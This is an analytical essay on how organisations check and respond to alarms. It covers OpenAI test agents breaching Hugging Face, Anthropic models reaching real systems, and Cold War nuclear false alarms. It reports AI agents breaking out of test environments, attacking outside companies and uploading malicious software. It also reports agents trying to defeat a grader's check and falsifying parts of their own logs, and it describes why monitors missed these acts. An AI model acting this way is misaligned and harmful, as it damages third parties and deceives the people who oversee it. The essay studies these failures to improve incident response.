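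Hugging Face considered two kinds of culprit, a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had broken and an open-weight model without any. It did not consider the actual source, an AI developer's own test, though it came close when it noted that the attacking system seemed to be built on a tool for security research. It accused nobody by name. Its main error was to assume that somebody had intended the attack. That assumption was natural and did little harm, because a police report about an unknown attacker does not commit anyone to a particular suspect.

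OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's own staff had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service. Hugging Face was now describing a swarm of agents that worked from short-lived test environments. The connection is clear in hindsight, but at the time OpenAI regarded its own incident as fixed, so its staff had little reason to search their records for the cause of another company's.

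### How the two companies matched their evidence

The next alert at OpenAI, on Sunday 19 July, concerned unusual activity on accounts connected with the same internal service. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym again and this time began stopping the tests. According to OpenAI, nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. But the agents had been keeping files in an outside storage account, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials there. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack it had announced on 16 July.

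A credential of this kind is usually a long random string, so two unrelated investigations will not find the same one by chance. But they could both find one that had been exposed on the public internet, where any thief could have copied it, and some of the credentials that the agents used had been exposed in this way. OpenAI does not specify whether the two matching credentials were among these, and it took the match to mean only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal service and the same outside storage account.

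Some invented numbers show why these overlaps mattered. Suppose the odds that the two incidents were really one started at 1 to 1,000. If the matching credentials were 200 times as likely with one incident as with two, the odds would rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent. If the network name and the storage account together were another 1,000 times as likely with one incident, the odds would rise to 200 to 1, or more than 99 per cent. A second thief might well have found the same exposed credentials, but is very unlikely to have also worked through OpenAI's internal service. The two companies had also collected their records separately, whereas the men on the Vincennes may have been repeating one another.

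Neither company could easily have settled the matter alone. OpenAI had the credentials but did not know they were involved in Hugging Face's case, and Hugging Face had a network name but had not publicly tied it to anyone. The answer emerged when one firm, as a routine courtesy, warned another about leaked credentials.

### Containment and the new pause rule

OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection the same day and told the public on 21 July. Its early statements gave little detail. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that account with the few lines OpenAI had offered.

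OpenAI shut down the systems involved in stages. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had since identified from the same family.

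The steps grew more drastic as the evidence accumulated, as in a graded response, although OpenAI doesn't describe a plan that set the order in advance. Part of the delay may have been practical. When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing a tool to find and halt every test of a given type across the organisation.

The report also introduces a rule for the most serious alerts, which now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The new rule is much the same as Admiral Crowe's standard for the airliner. That standard was terrible for firing a missile, but it is reasonable for a pause that staff can reverse the same afternoon.

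The rule will cause many needless pauses, because half an hour is rarely enough time to find conclusive proof. Whether staff keep following it probably depends on how often they are paged. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they should catch it, and a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

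### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

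OpenAI's technical report describes agents that searched online for solutions to their test. METR concluded, more specifically, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get round this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. Responders could not have guessed this motive from an alert about network scanning.

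METR's evidence on the records themselves is more worrying for anyone who has to check an explanation quickly. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded, on a small scale, in making some of their recorded actions look like different ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and neither suggests that tampering misled the staff in June or July. But responders usually treat the log as impartial evidence, as Fogarty's team could treat the Aegis recordings, and here the systems under investigation were trying to edit it.

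The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they would study and could redact non-public information, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what is noted in the text. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR stands by its findings, but it admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting choices.

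METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for improvement and the events of May. METR therefore confirms a good deal about what the agents did but almost nothing about which employees knew of it. The evidence for the advice of 27 June, and for what the leaders did not know on 5 July, is OpenAI's own account. That account is somewhat credible because these details embarrass the company. However, OpenAI had outside lawyers throughout the response, and companies in that position choose their words carefully.

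### Anthropic's quick search

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Within nine days, on 30 July, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and gave them access.

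To get the results out quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Only after that did the company scan 481 million transcripts, and it found no other case as serious as the four.

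The small search found three of the four incidents in just over a week. If Anthropic had waited for the complete search, other developers would have learned of the problem in September instead of July, when Anthropic's post urged them to search their own records. However, anyone affected in January probably heard about it several weeks later than the others. Preparing the records for the outside investigation exposed the gap before that investigation began.

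Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents held up less well than its first count of them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. When researchers reran parts of that case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", which it attributes partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

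An early statement can therefore be fairly reliable about what happened and who is affected but wrong about why. Crowe's first announcement about the airliner would have done less damage if he had said only that the ship had shot one down. Automatic checks can have the same weakness if they rely on the model's own account of events. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

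More cases became known after July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model access. In September the Australian government revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that officials had heard nothing for almost three months. On 2 October *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported one more case. The companies' announcements up to the end of July had therefore understated the scale of the problem.

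### Was any of this panic?

It is hard to find an overreaction at OpenAI before 20 July. The restart on 7 July is the closest to panic, in the sense of a hasty, poorly checked decision, but it was a decision to continue, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was afraid. The incentives of the engineer with the invoice agent fit these events better than panic does. Stopping a test would have delayed OpenAI's own work, while the harm from a missed warning fell on Hugging Face.

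Panic was most likely in the days after the two companies compared notes, when executives were following the response and the press had the story. The measures taken that week were severe, but they targeted systems that the evidence had implicated, and OpenAI took five days to stop the main model completely. Stopping the models derived from it may have been more than the evidence strictly required, but the company could reverse that decision and has made restarts depend on a review of each type of work.

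These alerts are famous because a break-in followed them, so they are not a representative sample. OpenAI's staff presumably dismissed many other alerts correctly in the same months. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the advice of 27 June was careless or a standard response to a kind of alert that is usually a false alarm.

The events also happened in tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's later experiments found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. How often models escape in such tests is therefore a poor guide to how often products will misbehave. The law may also treat products differently, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented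 the Hugging Face breach*.

Booth reports that observers called the attack the first real-world case of loss of control. It falls short of the strict definition because OpenAI regained control within days and the harm was bearable. He also points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. On-call staff would have faced a harder choice there too, because switching off a system that a hospital depends on can hurt patients even when the alarm is real, whereas pausing a hacking test harms nobody. Until 16 July no customers, reporters or ministers were demanding that OpenAI do something, so its calm in June is weak evidence of how a company would behave under that pressure.

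## How nuclear false alarms were checked before anyone acted

The officers who watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War had far less time than OpenAI's staff, and their mistakes could have done far more harm. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, or sooner if a submarine fired it, and missing a real attack or responding to a false alarm could have killed millions of people. The officers' equipment gave false warnings fairly often. Declassified records describe, in some cases minute by minute, how people determined that there was no attack.

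### The American warning conferences

After a run of false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the US Senate's armed services committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and some minutes later ground radars should detect the missile itself. Something that causes a false alert in one kind is unlikely to cause one in the other, so reports from both are the kind of independent evidence that counts most under Bayes' rule.

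Four command posts received the data: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup in Maryland. The satellites reported directly to all four, as did the newest radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its results to the other three posts.

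When something ambiguous appeared, the duty officers at these posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and could order steps to help forces survive, such as getting aircraft ready to leave. The last level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each took place:

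| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior figures, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven display conferences a day, and about one threat assessment conference for every 960 display conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon, staff kept the incident below that level, so there were probably only four threat assessment conferences.

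In a little-known false alarm on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. One of three West Coast radars was reporting, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) described the call to Brzezinski later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. He had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer, he wrote, should technically have started a more urgent call, to Brzezinski and the defense secretary among others. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

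Official reports later attributed the alarm to a piece of rocket falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made this explanation look less probable. The duty officer had correctly ruled out an attack although no one knew what the radar had detected.

In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four real missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference on the launch ended after five minutes, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The other two threat assessment conferences dealt with much larger apparent attacks.

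### November 1979: simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine missiles. The data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. Former CIA director Robert Gates later estimated that the president would have had three to seven minutes to respond.

NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. In a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. He wrote that it took less than six minutes to dismiss the threat,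 while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

Staff were using training software to test NORAD's computers when it somehow crossed into the live display and set off this alarm. Many popular accounts instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents, calls that a distortion. NORAD's investigators never found out how the software reached the live display. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

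The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret, and Carter could check what he said.

The most famous story about the false alarm of 9 November 1979 may actually be about the one on 3 June 1980. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. He called again to say it was a false alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. Both the National Security Archive and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date this to 9 November. But the November alarm came in the middle of the morning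 in Washington, and officials quoted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) said that nobody had thought it urgent enough to notify top officials. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits Gates's account better, though the date of the calls remains uncertain.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

That night the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still followed his instructions for any indication of attack and ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that this took under two minutes. The screens cleared, then filled with land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first signal, the Pentagon's screens began to show 200 missiles.

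Staff at the command posts could tell the warning was an error because the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern made no sense as an attack, and the numbers differed between posts. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes displays that went from two missiles to zero to 200. Staff at all four posts soon agreed that the data was wrong, though nobody knew where it came from.

The Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under the standing rules, such a conference also set off protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It left the ground after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

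The cause of the false alarm was a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for the other posts. To show that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent those posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

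Three days later NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration. At 3:38 p.m., false missiles appeared on the other posts' screens and the bomber crews started their engines again. A program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat of the error failed to do so. Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

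The repairs dealt with each of these weaknesses. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. A secure telephone link kept the centres in constant contact, according to a fact sheet Brzezinski (1980) sent the defense secretary. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) summarises new rules under which Strategic Air Command would not put its forces on alert until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors reported it directly. NORAD also built a separate $16 million computer site for tests. It had asked for something similar before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

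### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. American land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the political leadership would have needed part of that time.

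Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes a network of radars and satellites, with some satellites in highly elliptical orbits. From these orbits, a satellite could watch American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. When the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up near the autumn equinox, sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

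Petrov judged the alarm false and reported this by telephone. The Arms Control Association quotes him as reasoning that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the new system. The ground radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, and they detected nothing then.

Petrov is very unlikely to have prevented a nuclear war alone, although many retellings conclude that he did, and the association also writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. He analysed data and had no authority to launch anything. At least three more levels of command stood between his centre and a decision, and someone at one of them would probably have recognised the error. Even if nobody had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missiles would have been launched until the system detected nuclear explosions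 on Soviet soil.

Petrov's judgement was still valuable, because it gave his superiors a doubtful report instead of a confident one when tensions were high. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, point to the American missiles about to arrive in Europe and to preparations for a NATO exercise. Soviet forces had also shot down a Korean airliner that month. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might "inadvertently" have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. In November 1979, officers had found it easier to doubt their screens because a surprise attack in peacetime seemed implausible, but Petrov's superiors had more reason to believe a warning.

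### January 1995: a real rocket

Petrov's rule about five missiles would have been little help twelve years later. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a single large rocket climbing from the coast of Norway, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. According to the Arms Control Association, the rocket looked like the first phase of an American attack. Russian planners feared that one missile from a submarine might explode high above them and blind their radars before a larger strike. A submarine missile fired from so close could have arrived in about ten minutes.

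The warning went up the chain to President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and Inter Press Service repeats the common version that he activated it in response to the rocket. The operators kept tracking the rocket until it was clearly heading away from Russia, and no other missiles followed.

This evidence falls well short of showing that Yeltsin came within minutes of launching, as some accounts claim. The briefcase connects the president with his commanders, and opening it does not launch missiles. The claim also rests heavily on Yeltsin's own remark, made while the war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reason to want to look decisive. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms in 1995, which probably helped keep the alarm from escalating.

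The danger is real despite these checks. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, counts a launch after a false or misread warning among the serious risks of the two arsenals.

### January 2018: the alert in Hawaii

The Hawaii false alarm came from a drill, not a sensor. On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift. He telephoned the incoming staff, posing as US Pacific Command, and played a recording about a missile attack. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but in between it included the words "this is not a drill". One officer said he heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 he sent a real alert telling people across the state to take shelter from an incoming missile.

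State officials first said that an employee had pushed the wrong button. In its April report, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the alert system, found that he had meant to send the alert because he believed the attack was real. His colleagues had understood that it was a drill, but the system let one person send an alert without anyone else's approval. The software's confirmation prompt didn't stop him because he was sure he should send it.

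A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, and officials had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes' warning. People sheltered in bathrooms and garages and telephoned their families, and a widely shared video showed adults lowering children into a storm drain. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later analysed thousands of tweets from that morning. Before the correction, people wrote about their fear, passed the warning on and tried to find out whether it was true. Afterwards, many expressed anger and distrust of the authorities, and others said they had not known what to do. People were terrified, but their behaviour mostly fits the finding in disaster research that frightened people look for information and for one another.

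Within about three minutes, officials had told the governor about the mistake and confirmed with the Pacific Command that there was no missile. They soon cancelled the alert, but this only stopped further transmission and sent nothing to people who had already received the warning. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert and well after a real missile would have landed. Nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm, so staff had to decide what kind of message to send, consult the federal emergency agency and write the text. Telephone lines were also congested.

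The agency had practiced sending warnings but not retracting them. In the four military cases, the alarm reached only people who could correct it by telephoning one another. Correcting a warning takes much longer than checking it once more than a million people have received it.

### Safeguards that cause alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack. A backup makes such a system harder to understand, can hide the failure of the part it backs up, and may lead people to take more risks because they feel protected.

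In one of Sagan's examples, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in 1968 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. It had been circling there partly to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that commanders would know if an attack destroyed the radar. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of the bombs had gone off, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

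The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 2018 support Sagan's argument, because all three came from tests or checks. A software test caused the 1979 alarm, line-check messages caused the first alert of June 1980, and a drill caused the 2018 alarm. NORAD caused the second June 1980 alert while looking for the fault behind the first. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 were also being tested, but the danger they posed was real.

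Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the bombers needed many further orders before they could attack. Brown had drawn a similar conclusion in 1979. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis".

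Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that Sagan had no access to documents that have since been declassified. They contain evidence both for and against the safeguards. Brown's report on the November 1979 alarm confirms that officers noticed within a minute that the sensors were silent, which is impressive. But his June 1980 memo describes an earlier false alert, on 28 May, that the public did not learn about for decades. It also describes the failure of the program that NORAD had installed to prevent a repeat.

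The two views partly concern different safeguards. Comparing NORAD's data with the sensors exposed the error in both years, and there is no record of this comparison causing an alarm. The safeguards that backfired sent messages or moved aircraft, which could prompt others to react. An organisation that adds a safeguard should therefore consider what other people will see if it misfires.

Sagan's other criticisms, as the National Security Archive summarises them, are harder to answer. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual when the fault lay in how they had designed parts of the system. He also argued that the same false alert could have gone worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if high tension had made officers more nervous. Some people in the government shared his doubt that the military would learn. In June 1980 Odom, in *Missile Attack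 Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the military could not "be left to review the problems alone".

The military learned something between the two years. In June 1980, NORAD did not launch fighters, and the president's command aircraft taxied but stayed on the ground. Progress on the computers was slower, and according to a summary of testimony by GAO (1985), the system still used incompatible ones five years later.

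One country's reaction could also have triggered another's. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen, and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

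### What a record without a launch can show

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each alarm has the same unknown probability of ending in a launch. Four alarms without a launch rule out only probabilities above about 53 per cent, since a higher probability would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The same calculation puts the upper limit on that probability at about 2 per cent using all 147 display conferences about possible threats, and at 0.08 per cent using all 3,850 display conferences.

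The number of nuclear false alarms varies nearly 700-fold depending on what is counted, and officials did not agree on what to count. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

The calculation also does not account for differences between the alarms. Most display conferences dealt with harmless events that nobody took for an attack, so they are weak evidence of how officers would handle a convincing alarm. Most of the convincing alarms came in fairly calm times. Even if the superpowers had spent one week in twenty in acute crisis, there would be about an 81 per cent chance that all four threat assessment conferences fell outside a crisis, and if they did, the American record would contain no test of the conditions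 that worried Sagan most.

The record of false alarms is also subject to survivorship bias. If one had started a nuclear war, far fewer people would be alive to study it, and the files might have burned. Survivors will therefore tend to find a history of alarms that somebody caught in time, whether the true risk was one in a thousand or one in ten. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence, and many people would probably survive even a nuclear war. Still, nobody can infer the risk from the cases that ended well. Near misses don't settle the question either, because the same event can be taken as proof that the safeguards hold or as a warning that they almost failed.

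The cases are better evidence about method, because they record which check exposed each error and how long it took.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

NORAD's most effective check was to compare its computers' warnings with data from satellites and radars, which were separate from the computers that failed. An AI incident may not allow this check. The engineer with the invoice agent may have three monitors, but all of them probably read the same log, and some of OpenAI's agents managed to falsify parts of their logs. Her closest equivalent to a radar is a record that the agent cannot reach, such as the cloud provider's data on network traffic or the logs of the server that received the requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face was the independent source of evidence, but OpenAI did not know this.

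NORAD also had known patterns to check warnings against. It compared each flare of heat its satellites detected with those of earlier Soviet launches, and its officers knew roughly how a real attack would unfold, so a jump from two missiles to zero to 200 looked wrong. No one has a comparable pattern for an AI system escaping control.

American warning data all went to four command posts with permanent lines between them, and even then NORAD couldn't see what it was sending. In an AI incident, the evidence may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider, several customers and a victim, and these parties may be competitors or expect to sue one another. They also face far more alerts than NORAD did, so they can't hold a conference about each one.

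The time available to check a warning varies much more in AI incidents than it did for missiles. An agent can copy a password in seconds, too fast for anyone to check, so only an automatic and easily reversible block would help. The attack on Hugging Face took hours, which is long enough for one company to telephone another. A procedure that forces a decision within minutes would have suited the attack itself, but in the weeks before it, OpenAI's staff had time to investigate their first warnings properly.

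Some nuclear practices carry over to AI incidents. Pausing an AI agent resembles ordering a bomber's engines started, because staff can do either on weak evidence and reverse it within the hour. Hart and Goldwater also advised separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it, because the two tasks involve different considerations. An AI company could do the same, so that the team whose release schedule would suffer does not decide whether an alert is serious.

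But none of the American warnings in this record came from a real attack, so the officers who doubted their screens were always right. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The AI alerts of June and July 2026 were true. If staff had learned from NORAD only that alarming data usually means a harmless fault, they would have let the tests continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

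## Shutting an AI system down in a hurry

If OpenAI's staff had stopped the hacking test on 27 June, they would have lost little besides time. A company that sells an AI service would do more damage by switching it off, because its customers have built their work around it. Suppose the engineer watching the invoice agent decides at 2:20 to disconnect all of her company's few hundred customers.

### How stopping causes harm

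When the operator shuts the agent down, the trouble starts in systems she cannot see. One customer's warehouse software releases goods only after the agent has approved the supplier's invoice, so at six in the morning the lorries leave half empty. Her own screens show that the service has stopped, as she intended.

Some tasks will also have stopped halfway. If the agent had sent 40 payments but recorded only 31 of them, it may pay nine suppliers twice when it restarts. Programmers usually guard against this by grouping steps so that either all of them happen or none does. That is difficult for an agent that works through email, websites and other companies' software, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

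Customers with bills due by noon won't wait for an explanation of the shutdown. Some will connect a different model that nobody has tested on their invoices, and a hurried employee may give it wider permissions than the old one had. If an attacker hid commands in an invoice, the new model could read the same invoice and obey them.

The shutdown may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Ending a program erases its working memory, including its open connections and the text it was reading. If the engineer also deletes the rented machine, she may never learn which of the five possible causes was responsible, which would leave her no good basis for deciding when to switch the agent back on.

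All of this gets worse if other companies using the same model hear the news and disconnect their agents that morning. Each may have a sound plan for a short outage, but the plans probably rely on the same few substitutes, which could slow down or fail when everyone switches to them at once.

### Three Mile Island and Knight Capital

A machine can still be dangerous after it is switched off. On 28 March 1979, the water pumps failed at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

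Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they turned off one emergency pump and sharply cut the flow from the other. But the reactor itself was running low on water even as the tank filled. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that it would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

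An AI company could make a similar mistake by switching off a safety filter that seems to be malfunctioning but is actually responding to an attack.

Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital removed the wrong software during an incident on 1 August 2012, when the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order issued against Knight in 2013, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading program, and the eighth server still contained that program. When customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, the old program kept sending out orders without registering that they had already been filled.

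Knight's staff could see a flood of trades but did not know the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Going back to the previous version is standard advice when new software fails, but here the previous version contained the fault, so those seven servers started running the old program too.

Knight's loss is also a good argument for speed. At the average rate of loss, cutting every server off from the exchanges in the first minute would have limited the total to about $10 million. Before trading opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Stopping everything would have helped even without a correct diagnosis, which the partial fix required and nobody had yet made.

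### When many people stop at once

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the crash to one large automated sale of futures on the S&P 500 share index when investors were already nervous. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and then rapidly traded them with one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

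As prices swung sharply, many trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check the data and their firms' losses. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together these firms had supplied most of the offers to buy and sell, and their withdrawal left hardly anyone to trade with. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

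A pause also helped end the fall. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers had time to return, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The exchange had stopped everyone in that market at once and for a fixed time, whereas the firms had withdrawn one by one and nobody knew when they would be back. The safeguard did not cover individual shares, which kept trading at absurd prices for some minutes.

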